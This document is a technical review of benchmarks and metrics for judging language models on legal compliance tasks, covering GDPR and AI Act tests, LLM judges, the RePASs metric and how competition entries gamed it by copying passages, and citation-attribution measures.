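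The published figures for the top model, GPT-5.5, are inconsistent. Its coverage of 86.19% and adherence to prohibitions of 97.41% give an overall score of 90.7 under the benchmark's formula, but the published score is 79.34. The formula reproduces the overall scores of the other 23 models, so one of the GPT-5.5 entries is probably wrong. Readers can find the inconsistency because the benchmark has a simple formula and published components, but they could not check a single grade from a language model this way.

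### Consistent documents and complete documents

Checklists also work for whole documents. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires an organisation to write an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Article 35(7) lists four parts: a description of the processing and its purposes, an analysis of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to the people concerned, and the measures to reduce those risks. The law sets no format beyond this.

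In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) merged two published templates into a list of fields and marked those the law requires. Five models then wrote an assessment for the same case, 20 times for each of four prompts. The sparsest prompt let the model choose the sections, another quoted Article 35(7), and the most detailed listed 21 required items. The team measured how regularly the same fields recurred across the 20 runs (consistency) and how much of the required content was present (completeness).

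Qwen 2.5 7B was the most consistent model but not the most complete. Its consistency was 0.90 to 0.92 whatever the prompt, but its assessments were less complete when the prompt gave little guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced highly complete assessments with every prompt, although its consistency was only 0.51 when it received the bare text of the law and 0.77 with the detailed prompt. A model that leaves out the same required field twenty times in a row would still score well on a test of consistency.

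On average, the models included the required field on compliance mechanisms less than half the time. Several also left out the residual risk, the risk that remains after the organisation takes protective measures. A missing field is a definite finding that a reviewer can act on, but a completed field is weaker evidence because an entry such as "residual risk: low" may be unjustified. The study did not test whether the models' risk assessments were right.

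The same five models also filled in battery passports, the digital product records that EU battery law introduces. The required fields are fixed, and the models included nearly all of them with every prompt. But only 63.2% of the 400 outputs conformed to the technical format, and only 13 passed the full validation. More detailed prompts reduced conformity to the format, from 98% with the text of the regulation to 5% with the longest prompt. A more specific rule made it easier to include the right content, but an organisation would still need to check separately that other systems could read the file.

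### Applying rules in order of precedence

A checklist treats every item as independent, but legal rules often override each other. For example, consent can make processing personal data lawful, but a child's consent may not count without a parent's. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds this order of precedence into the test.

They sort the provisions of a law into four levels. Rules on whether the law applies at all come first, followed by special conditions (for instance on children or health data), ordinary provisions, and general principles. For GDPR cases, a language model answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each provision instead of judging the whole case. A conventional program then combines the answers within each level, and the higher level prevails if two levels conflict. For AI Act cases, the model fills in a questionnaire about the system, and the program follows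 the answers through a decision graph to an outcome.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 600 AI Act cases and 628 GDPR cases with known outcomes. For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of cases each got right, first when asked directly and then with the rule-by-rule method.

| Model | AI Act, direct | AI Act, by rule | GDPR, direct | GDPR, by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 88.9 |
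| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 90.4 | 80.9 |

The method greatly helped the weaker models on the AI Act, but on the GDPR it hurt the two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The GDPR scores also look better than they are, because 76% of the cases are violations, so a program that always answered "prohibited" would score 76%.

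One of Gemini's errors suggests a reason for the decline. In this case, Microsoft had updated its privacy policy and informed all users, which the benchmark counts as permitted. Processing is lawful under the GDPR only if at least one of several legal grounds applies. Gemini found that users had been informed but had not consented, that the description mentioned no legal obligation, and that it was too short to tell whether a contract made the processing necessary. Because no ground was marked "yes", the program returned "prohibited". Li and colleagues consider the model's reasoning fair and say the case may be unlawful, so the benchmark probably counts some defensible answers as mistakes.

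A "not sure" can be the most useful part of the result. The three models examined found at least one relevant unknown in 98% to 100% of cases, and about five to seven per case on average. Many of these gaps probably don't matter, because the GDPR part covers 32 factors and no short description could address them all. But some do seem to matter. GPT-4o-mini marked the legal ground "not sure" in 69% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 40% of those it got right. The other two models showed little or no such difference. A benchmark that accepts only "compliant" and "non-compliant" forces a model to guess in cases where a lawyer would ask the client another question.

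### Lawyers as graders

All these tests depend on someone deciding what the right answer is. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving lawyers and language models the same compliance questions. Because companies seldom publish their technical documentation, the team had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems and instructed it to make about a third compliant and the rest non-compliant. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles, including Article 12 on record-keeping. Six people with legal training rated the excerpts, with three rating each one, on a scale from 1 (very probably non-compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant).

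The raters agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.651. In the most extreme case, three people rated the risk management of a credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two raters, one consistently strict and the other consistently lenient. Without them, α would have been 0.786, but the team kept both raters' scores to avoid excluding people after seeing the results. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the law was so new that no court had interpreted the provisions.

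Ten models then rated the same excerpts, and the team compared each model with the median of the three human ratings. The main measure was a weighted version of Cohen's κ,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of excerpts that the lawyers rated *i* and the model rated *j*, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Squaring the difference makes a gap of four points count 16 times as much as a gap of one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.863 and was within one point of the median on all but 7 excerpts. The lowest value was 0.624, for o3-mini.

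The α of 0.651 compares individual raters with each other, whereas Gemini was compared with a median, which evens out differences between strict and lenient raters, so the results don't show that Gemini is a better judge than a lawyer. A fairer test would compare each lawyer, and then the model, with the median of the remaining lawyers.

The direction of the errors also matters. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini ranked the excerpts about equally well, with Spearman correlations of 0.78 and 0.80. But o3-mini rated 54.2% of the excerpts as more compliant than the lawyers did and only 1.7% as less compliant. On average, it was 0.74 points too lenient, while Claude was 0.15 points too strict. Marino and Lane regard false findings of compliance as especially serious, because nobody repairs a system that has passed. Asking GPT-4o, another lenient model, for harsh and critical ratings reduced its leniency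 but worsened its agreement with the lawyers on every other measure.

The excerpts limit what the results can show. The lawyers gave them a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5, but a language model devised the violations, and other language models may find these easier to detect than the ones real companies commit. The test also covers only what the documents describe, so an excerpt about Article 12 could earn a 5 for an excellent logging design even if the finished system kept no logs.

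### Language models as graders

Lawyers are too expensive to grade every output of a system in daily use, so most proposals for continuous checks rely on LLM judges. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four models small enough to run on a laptop as judges. The test set had 49 pairs of prompts and responses, each with four yes-or-no questions on transparency, human oversight, privacy, manipulation or prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Dussert based the expected answers on published decisions and guidance, mainly from French and EU authorities, but experts had not yet validated those answers. Each judge answered the four questions in three orders.

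| Judge | Agreement, original order | Reversed | Mixed | Reasons that support the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini (3.8B) | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 92.6% |
| Mistral (7B) | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 92.7% |

The last column comes from a separate set of outputs and shows how often the judge's written reason clearly supported its score. Mistral did best on this measure, so it would look excellent in a spot check of its written reasons, but it agreed with the expected answers about as often as a coin toss would. Its results were also identical on every criterion in all three orders. This would make sense if it gave nearly the same answers whatever the text, and Dussert says small models tend to answer "compliant" by default.

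When the questions were mixed, phi4-mini's agreement on privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5%, though question order should not affect a legal assessment. Each criterion had only about ten cases, so individual figures like these are very uncertain. Dussert puts the realistic margin of error at about 30 percentage points in either direction.

Dussert's framework, GOVLLM, assigns each criterion to the judge that does best on it. The resulting panel agreed with the expected answers 72.6% of the time, against 69.1% for the best single judge. However, Dussert chose the panel and measured its performance on the same 49 cases, which favours the panel, so its advantage could disappear on new ones. GOVLLM also sends an output to a person when the judges disagree strongly. This is sensible if the judges are competent, because disagreement may then indicate a legal grey area, but with judges this weak it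 may only mean that one of them has misread the text. In one case, phi4-mini gave an output 0 and Qwen gave it 1, the two ends of the scale.

Larger models give steadier verdicts, but their reasons can still vary from run to run. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models, ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, check whether 320 texts for personnel departments followed their instructions. Each model assessed every text 90 times at the setting that minimises randomness. On average, the verdicts were the same in more than 99% of runs.

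Shergadwala then grouped the reasons a judge gave for the same text and measured the share in the largest group. The share was 96% when the judge had to count the project examples in a performance review. When it had to decide whether the review stayed within 200 words, the share was 19%, because the judge kept reporting different word counts. For style, such as whether a statement was motivating or action-oriented, the share ranged from 35% to 83%.

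These figures measure repetition, not accuracy, so they do not show that the verdicts were wrong. The low figures for style may be harmless, since a motivating text can contain several good examples and a judge may cite a different one each time. But a text has only one correct word count. If the most common answer accounts for 19% of runs on average, at least four out of five counts must have been wrong, even where the verdict was right. An auditor who kept these reasons as evidence would therefore be keeping mostly incorrect counts. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for everything code can check, such as word limits, file formats and required phrases, and keeping LLM judges for questions of meaning.

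Data protection law also affects the choice of judge. Dussert treats local evaluation as a regulatory requirement for some organisations, because sending customer data to an outside model could itself break the rules being tested. Lucas and colleagues consider outside judges possible but more complicated, because Article 28 of the GDPR requires a formal agreement before a third party processes personal data for an organisation. Their evaluation tool, designed for compliance officers to use without programming, runs BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore on the organisation's own server and contacts outside providers only for LLM judges. The scores that are easiest to keep in-house are therefore the least able to detect a reversed duty.

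### What a passing score is worth

The best argument for these benchmarks is that without them there is often no test at all. A provider can do little with a duty to be "appropriately" explainable until someone proposes a way to measure it. Lawyers can then object to the proposal and engineers can improve it. Even the failures are informative. Guldimann and colleagues, for example, identified requirements that no existing tool could assess. Manual assessment is also slow and expensive. Marino and colleagues cite estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 for one system, and few organisations would want to repeat that after every update.

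The main objection is that a high score does not establish legal conformity, and the benchmark makers largely agree. Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that nobody should read its results as legally binding. Marino and colleagues describe their benchmark as a starting point and not as a sign that models are ready for legal practice. A dashboard that shows "92% compliant with the AI Act" without these warnings could mislead a buyer, manager or regulator, because the law does not define compliance as a percentage and the missing 8% could be a prohibited practice.

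A widely used benchmark would also give developers an incentive to write for the grader. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could adjust their technical documentation to get a favourable assessment from a language model. This would be easy if the model were given only the documentation, because a developer could claim better logging than the system has. Comparing the documentation with records from the running system would make this much harder.

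How much a result proves depends on the kind of test. A simple program can establish that an impact assessment is incomplete because it has no section on risks to individuals, but a person has to judge whether an existing section is adequate. An LLM judge can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a text, so a firm that relies on one should measure, for each rule, how often it passes texts that experts have failed.

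Official technical standards could eventually give some tests more legal weight. European standards bodies are writing specifications for the high-risk duties, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to conform with the Act. Marino and colleagues describe these specifications as still under development in the February 2026 version of their paper. A benchmark based on the final specifications could help a provider show that it had followed them, but the presumption can be rebutted, for example with evidence of how the system behaved in use.

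## Metrics for answers to regulatory questions

In AIReg-Bench, graders judged from a system's documents whether it complied. Compliance officers also have questions about the rules themselves, such as which transactions the firm must report and by when, and they need answers that state every relevant duty correctly. *RegNLP in Action* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a metric for such answers, the Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score (RePASs).

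The RePASs metric was published with ObliQA, a set of 27,869 questions on 40 regulatory documents from Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial centre with its own regulator. GPT-4 wrote the questions from passages in the documents, and a small entailment model then removed passages that seemed to contradict their question. About three quarters of the questions are based on a single passage. Experts checked a small subset, accepted all of its questions and judged 86% of its passages relevant.

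Systems evaluated on this test use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from passages retrieved from the documents. ObliQA lists the correct passages for each question but has no reference answers, so RePASs compares an answer with the passages instead.

### How RePASs scores an answer

The program cuts the answer into sentences $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the passages into sentences $p_1, p_2, \dots$. A classifier built on LegalBERT, a language model trained on legal text, picks out the passage sentences that state an obligation, $o_1, \dots, o_M$. Entailment models then estimate the probability that one sentence supports ($P_{\text{ent}}$) or contradicts ($P_{\text{con}}$) another:

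$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} P_{\text{ent}}(p_j \to a_i), \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} P_{\text{con}}(p_j \to a_i)$$

$$OC = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\max_{l} P_{\text{ent}}(a_l \to o_k) > 0.7\right]$$

For the entailment score *E*, the program finds the passage sentence that best supports each answer sentence and averages these best probabilities. The contradiction score *C* works the same way with the passage sentence that most contradicts each answer sentence. Obligation coverage, *OC*, runs in the other direction. An obligation counts as covered if at least one answer sentence entails it with a probability above 0.7, so 0.71 counts fully and 0.69 counts for nothing. The composite is

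$$\text{RePASs} = \frac{E - C + OC + 1}{3}$$

The sum *E* − *C* + *OC* can range from −1 to 2, so the last step rescales it to between 0 and 1. Gokhan and colleagues applied the metric to answers that ADGM experts had written to real questions. *E*, *C* and *OC* were 0.764, 0.334 and 1.000, which gives a score of (0.764 − 0.334 + 1.000 + 1)/3 = 0.810.

The added 1 makes low scores look better than they are. An irrelevant answer that had no support in the passages, contradicted nothing and covered no obligation would still score 0.33. In a later competition, the organisers' GPT-4 baseline scored 0.455. The added 1 contributed 0.333 of that, entailment added 0.103 and coverage 0.059, and contradiction subtracted 0.040.

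Averaging also hides single errors. Suppose an answer correctly copies nine of the ten obligations in the passages but reverses the other, and the entailment models judge every sentence perfectly. *E* and *OC* fall to 0.9, *C* rises to 0.1, and the composite is 0.90. The answer would outscore the experts even though it tells a firm to do the opposite of one of its duties.

### What the expert answers could and could not validate

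The experts' contradiction score of about a third is odd, because their answers set the standard. Some of their sentences may have conflicted with the passages, but the formula probably accounts for much of the score. It keeps the highest contradiction probability over all passage sentences, so one false alarm is enough to raise the score. If each comparison had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm and the passages had 20 sentences, about a third of correct answer sentences would trigger at least one.

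In *MST-R*, Malviya, Dhingra and Singh (2024) report some direct evidence of false alarms. An entailment model scored pairs of sentences within the ADGM rules as contradictory when they thought it should have scored them as neutral. A general rule and its exception could easily be scored as contradictory by a model given only one sentence from each.

Gokhan and colleagues took the experts' high composite score as a sign that RePASs agrees well with expert judgement. They also listed the BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore results for the same answers. But the comparison included only good answers, so it could not show whether RePASs separates good answers from bad ones. A program that returned 0.81 for any text would have done equally well. A better test would have included wrong, incomplete and evasive answers to the same questions, each graded by experts.

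The experts' perfect coverage is also less informative than it looks, because ADGM supplied both the answers and the obligations relevant to each question. In ordinary use, the obligations come from whatever passages the search returned. Some may be irrelevant to the question, but an answer still loses coverage by leaving them out. If the search misses a necessary passage, its obligations are not counted, so an answer can have full coverage and still omit the duty that the officer asked about.

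### The 2025 shared task

A public competition soon provided the bad answers that the validation lacked. In *Shared Task RIRAG-2025* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 19 teams built systems for ObliQA, and the organisers tested these systems on 446 unseen questions. One part of the competition scored the retrieved passages, and the other scored the answers with RePASs.

In *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025*, Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024) set out to exploit RePASs. They ran the metric's own obligation classifier on the retrieved passages and joined the sentences it selected. The resulting answers scored 0.947, although no language model wrote any of the text.

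The team compared this result with a score of 0.859 for human experts. That score comes from another version of Gokhan and colleagues' paper, which gives slightly different component scores for the expert answers. The comparison is rough because the experts answered different questions, but the expert score in either version is well below 0.947.

| Answers | E | C | OC | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
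| Copied obligation sentences | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Human experts, as cited by the team | 0.837 | 0.260 | 1.000 | 0.859 |
| Generated, selected and refined | 0.446 | 0.031 | 0.502 | 0.639 |
| Each obligation reworded by a model | 0.375 | 0.110 | 0.423 | 0.562 |
| Organisers' GPT-4 baseline | 0.310 | 0.120 | 0.176 | 0.455 |

The team used the classifier to identify the sentences that would count toward the metric, which is how they got their coverage score. The near-perfect entailment score surprised them because they had not aimed for it, but it follows from the formula. Every copied sentence has an identical sentence in the passages, and any sentence entails itself.

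Malviya and colleagues showed that an answer can score well without the classifier. They proved that pasting together all the retrieved passages earns the maximum score of 1, provided that each sentence entails itself and no two sentences contradict each other. In practice, the pasted passages scored 0.947 on the public test questions, while answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, scored 0.41. When the researchers removed the full stops, turning the text into a single sentence, it still scored 0.801, almost the same as the 0.810 for expert answers.

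They also had an LLM judge rate the pasted passages and the Llama answers for relevance, directness and detail. The Llama answers scored 3.91 and the pasted passages 2.82. The judge's input included the question, but RePASs takes only the answer and the passages, so it cannot measure whether the answer addresses what the user asked.

This team's best entry won the competition with a score of 0.973. The organisers list an "identity function" among its methods, and its component scores match those of copied text, so the winning answers were almost certainly the unedited retrieved passages. The runner-up scored 0.971 with nearly the same component scores, although the organisers list a language model among its methods.

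Copied passages have some use, because an officer can read them and copying cannot turn "must" into "must not". But they are search results, which the first part of the competition had already scored. The winning team's search found 78.7% of the relevant passages on average, and its RePASs score does not reflect the roughly one-fifth that it missed.

### Why rewording lowered the score

The Athens team's second system had GPT-4o mini turn each extracted obligation into part of an answer to the question. If the new sentence no longer covered the obligation according to RePASs, the model tried again, up to three attempts. The content should have been much the same, but the score fell from 0.947 to 0.562. Coverage fell by more than half and entailment by even more.

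RePASs compares single sentences, which penalizes good writing. Suppose one passage sentence requires a firm to report suspicious transactions and the next sets a deadline of three days. "You must report suspicious transactions within three days" is a correct summary, but neither passage sentence alone entails it. A sentence that applies a rule to the user's situation has the same problem, because the situation is described in the question, not the passages.

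Malviya and colleagues measured part of this effect by comparing blocks of four sentences instead of single sentences. For the same Llama answers, the entailment score rose from 0.215 to 0.362, the contradiction score fell from 0.091 to 0.029, and the composite rose from 0.41 to 0.49. Coverage hardly changed, rising from 0.129 to 0.137. It may be low because the answers left out many duties or because the retrieved passages contained many that the questions did not ask about, and the metric cannot distinguish between these explanations.

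The Athens team described the answers from its third system as readable and coherent. The system had GPT-4o write several answers, kept the one with the highest RePASs score, deleted sentences with above-average contradiction scores, and asked the model to insert missing obligations. It reached 0.639, the highest score among the systems that ranked below the human experts. This score is not independent evidence of quality, because the system used the metric at every step. Deleting sentences this way could also remove a correct exception if the metric scores it as contradicting the general rule.

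In their overview of the task, Gokhan and colleagues acknowledge that RePASs handles verbatim copying poorly and does not measure fluency. They plan to penalise excessive copying and add an LLM judge for fluency and cohesion. A copying penalty would stop systems from raising their scores by copying, but it could also lower the score of an answer that quotes a definition or mandatory warning exactly. Neither change would measure whether the answer fits the question, unless the judge is also given the question and grades relevance.

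### How later work uses the metric

Developers also use RePASs to make design decisions. In *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts*, Rayo, de la Rosa and Garrido (2025) chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.57, over the newer GPT-4o mini, which scored 0.44. They then put the three highest-scoring answers into the prompt as examples. One restates a single rule about reinsurance in almost the same words as the source passage. Given what the competition showed about copying, selecting by RePASs may favor answers that stay close to the source text over more helpful ones.

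Gokhan and Briscoe, who created the metric, also kept it in *Grounded Answers from Multi-Passage Regulations* (2025), but added more checks. They built ObliQA-MP, a set of 2,976 questions that each need at least two passages, and used GPT-4.1 to label 31,037 pairs of questions and passages. It labelled 20% of the passages as unconnected to their question, although these had passed the earlier entailment check. Only 14% were labelled as containing a direct answer, and most of the rest as giving related context. Experts have not yet audited the new labels.

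Their system must cite a passage for every obligation and say that the evidence is insufficient when the passages don't settle the question. Both rules help a reviewer, but RePASs rewards neither. It does not check whether a citation points to the right passage, and a correct refusal would probably score close to 0.33 because it covers no obligations. The system with the highest composite score, 0.509, had lower obligation coverage than a system ranked below it (0.198 against 0.232). A compliance department might rank those two the other way around.

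In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (September 2026) used RePASs to evaluate models small enough for a bank to run on its own hardware. They first reorganised ObliQA so that each document belongs to only one part of the dataset. Previously, questions from the same document appeared in both the training and the test data, so a model could have seen the relevant passage in training. They also report *E*, *C* and *OC* separately, because very different answers can get similar composite scores. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill scored 0.735, with coverage of 0.877 and a contradiction score of 0.365, while an adapted version of Qwen 2.5 scored 0.725, with coverage of 0.409 and a contradiction score of 0.157.

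The most informative safeguard was a closed-book control. Two models answered the questions without any passages, and RePASs then compared their answers with passages the models had not been given.

| Model | Passages | E | C | OC | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Teuken 7B | Yes | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |
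| Teuken 7B | No | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |

Without the rulebook, each model's score fell by only 0.011. The team read the closed-book answers and found plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out conditions and cited nothing. Vague statements such as "firms must maintain adequate controls" do well on two of the metric's three parts, because some sentence in the passage usually supports them and they are too general to contradict much. Coverage fell, but the lower contradiction score offset most of the loss.

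The closed-book runs covered only 132 and 89 questions, compared with 150 for the others, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The team concludes that nobody should rank systems by RePASs alone and that every study should report a closed-book baseline. The team also raised Qwen's score from 0.668 to 0.725 by fine-tuning, but describes this as a gain in RePASs, not as proof that the answers follow the rulebook more closely.

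The control also shows how hard it is to compare RePASs scores across papers. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.883 on entailment here without any passages, while the competition's GPT-4 baseline scored 0.310 with passages. The questions and passages differed, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap in favor of the model without passages. The scoring programs may have split the text into sentences differently, for example.

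RePASs is even less suitable for case law. On questions about Australian court decisions, contradiction scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.68, although the search found the right passage more often than it did for ADGM. Deußer and colleagues point out that judgments set out arguments the court later rejects. A correct summary of the decision contradicts those arguments, and RePASs penalizes the contradiction.

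### Questions and criteria written by experts

The 2026 EU AI Act Q&A Challenge used a more labour-intensive method, in which people decided in advance what a correct answer to each question had to contain. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) report the results in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* All three are affiliated with regenold GmbH, the German company that organised and funded the challenge, wrote the questions, ran the tests and published the ranking. Virgolin also works at Unlayer AI.

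The benchmark has 110 open-ended questions, each with up to five criteria and a list of the articles or annexes that the answer should cite. In one question, a contractor that runs a region's gas supply licenses an AI system, adapts it to local data and puts it into service under its own brand. Among other things, a correct answer must explain which provisions determine whether the contractor counts as a provider, and state that the contractor need not assess the system's impact on fundamental rights.

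An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, marks each criterion as pass or fail. The strict score is the percentage of questions for which an answer meets every criterion. A separate program scores the references by comparing the cited provisions *F* with the expected provisions *X*:

$$\text{reference correctness} = \frac{|X \cap F|}{|X|}, \qquad \text{reference conciseness} = \frac{|X|}{|X| + |F \setminus X|}$$

Correctness measures citation recall against an expert list, and conciseness penalises surplus references. For a question about an industrial robot, the experts expected Articles 43(3) and 71(1), and one assistant cited Articles 43(3) and 49(1). It found one of the two expected references and added one other, so its correctness was 0.50 and its conciseness 0.67.

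The organisers contacted about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five entered their own assistants without seeing the questions. Three general-purpose systems served as baselines: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with five retrieved excerpts from the Act, and an unnamed model with built-in search. Each system answered every question twice, once directly and once at the end of a longer conversation in which a simulated user objected to its first answer. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns come from the direct questions.

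| System | All criteria met | All criteria met after pushback | Expected references found | Reference conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3 | 87.0 | 95.7 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.5 with excerpts | 89.4 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 53.2 |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1 | 86.4 | 93.9 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1 | 84.8 | 89.7 | 52.3 |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2 | 80.0 | 70.8 | 50.9 |
| Anonymous company | 80.6 | 85.2 | 67.7 | 41.1 |
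| Unnamed search model | 70.9 | 76.7 | 53.6 | 48.9 |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7 | 61.8 | 66.0 | 68.2 |

Pharos Labs had the highest overall score, followed by Ansvar AI, and only these two entrants beat all three baselines. The overall score is the geometric mean of eight measures, including tone, speed and brevity. For the direct questions, it is about 92 for Pharos Labs, 87 for Ansvar AI and 84 for GPT-5.5 with excerpts. Most of this lead comes from shorter answers and fewer surplus references. Without the two conciseness measures, all three systems score between 94 and 95. On correctness alone, the specialised products did about as well as a general model with five excerpts from the law.

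Conciseness has some value for auditability, because a reviewer has to look up every surplus article. Tone had almost no value as a measure, because over 99% of tone judgments were passes, including nearly all of those for the system that met every criterion on fewer than two thirds of the questions.

The simulated user pushed back by saying that the answer might contain hallucinations, inviting the system to reconsider and then repeating the question. This had little effect on the best systems, and the unnamed search model improved. Pushback of this kind gives a weak system a second attempt. A user who insists on a particular wrong answer would be a harder test of whether a system gives in to pressure.

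Answer correctness and reference correctness correlated at only 0.18 across individual responses, which supports scoring them separately. Every system found the right article more often than the right paragraph. The unnamed search model's score fell from 83.0% for articles and annexes to 53.6% when the paragraph also had to match. Because the law's articles can run to many paragraphs, a reviewer needs longer to check a citation that gets only the article right.

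A human reviewer agreed with all 50 of the judge's decisions that the organisers sampled, although 15 of these concerned tone. This shows that the judge applied the criteria as written, but the criteria can be wrong. Systems most often failed the question of whether an AI system that structures or deduplicates information for a use on the Act's high-risk list is itself high-risk. The criterion requires a clear "no". The judge graded each of the 16 answers three times and gave 45 fails out of 48, including for an answer that began "Not necessarily". "Not necessarily" is arguably the better answer, because the exemption for narrow procedural tasks does not apply if the system profiles people, as stated in the benchmark's own simulated conversation. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference. One person wrote the annotations and a second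 reviewed them.

The benchmark also covers the original text of the AI Act but not the Digital Omnibus, so an assistant that correctly gives the postponed dates could lose marks. Keeping expert-written criteria up to date takes expert time, and a firm would need new criteria for every new question from its own staff. RePASs avoids this work because it needs only the passages.

Criteria also leave some errors undetected. The judge may not penalise an answer that meets every criterion but adds a false claim. Virgolin and colleagues chose not to measure whether the retrieved text supported each answer, because entrants might have refused to reveal how their search worked.

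## Checking each claim against its cited source

An assistant can meet every criterion that experts set for a question and still cite a provision that does not support its answer. Checking for this requires only the statement and the cited text, so an organisation can do it for every output, including answers to questions no expert has seen.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a statement *s* as Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) if the system supplies a passage *P* and an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". A true statement without a source therefore doesn't count as attributable. Much of the later work builds on this definition.

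The test applies to what a sentence means in context. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". An annotator can't check this sentence alone because it doesn't specify who "he" is or which date it refers to. The annotator first fills in these details and then looks at the source, which gives Harrison's birth date (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968). The source supports the answer without stating his age because the definition allows the reader to calculate it from the two dates.

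Whoever checks a claim must judge how much background knowledge the reader may add to the source. For example, a passage about "authorised firms" supports a statement about banks only if the reader knows that banks are authorised firms. Even so, trained annotators reached moderate to high agreement when checking answers, summaries and descriptions of tables.

By design, AIS does not measure whether the source is correct. The statement "According to last year's rulebook, firms have five days" can pass even if the deadline is now three days. Rashkin and colleagues recommend measuring source quality separately.

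### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the test in a benchmark called ALCE. It treats each sentence of an answer as a statement, which can cite up to three passages of 100 words, and an entailment model takes the place of the reader. Let $C$ be the set of passages cited for a statement $s$, and let $\phi(C, s)$ be 1 if the model finds that the passages together entail the statement and 0 if not. Citation recall for the statement is 1 if it has at least one citation and $\phi(C, s) = 1$. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if

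$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\},\, s) = 1$$

A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the statement by itself and the other cited passages support the statement without it. A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. ALCE averages recall over statements and precision over citations.

Suppose an answer about suspicious transactions has three sentences and cites five passages, P to T.

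| Statement | Content of the cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm must report a suspicious transaction within three days. | P: firms must report suspicious transactions. Q: these reports are due within three days. | 1 | P: 1, Q: 1 |
| It must keep a copy of the report for five years. | R: firms must keep copies of these reports for five years. S: the regulator publishes yearly totals. | 1 | R: 1, S: 0 |
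| It must not tell the customer about the report. | T: staff should consult the compliance officer before discussing a report with a customer. | 0 | T: 0 |

Recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and precision is 3/5, or 0.60. The first statement passes because ALCE joins the cited passages before checking them, whereas RePASs would look for a single sentence containing both the duty and the deadline. The third statement fails even though T is about the right subject. A reviewer who only glances at the source is most likely to miss this error.

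The precision rule handles partial support badly. If the first statement also cited a passage U that contained both the duty and the deadline, the rule would count P and Q as irrelevant, because neither is sufficient alone and U makes both unnecessary, though a reviewer might still want to see them. The precision scores were also less reliable than the recall scores, since the entailment model matched human labels in 77.6% of cases for precision and 85.1% for recall.

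As with RePASs, a system can score well by copying. An answer that consists of the first search result and cites it gets almost perfect citation scores. ALCE counters this by also scoring fluency, which falls when the copied passage is unnaturally long, and correctness, which falls when a short extract leaves out parts of the answer. A firm that uses only the citation scores loses this protection.

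Citation scores also measure something that correctness scores miss. In one test, ChatGPT answered factual questions from memory, and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Correctness was 38.3, close to the 40.4 ChatGPT scored when given the passages before answering, but citation recall was 26.7, compared with 73.6. These systems date from 2023, so the gap may have changed.

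### Existence, topic and support

A citation can point to a source that does not exist, a real source about something else, or a relevant source that does not support the statement, and each of these errors needs a different check.

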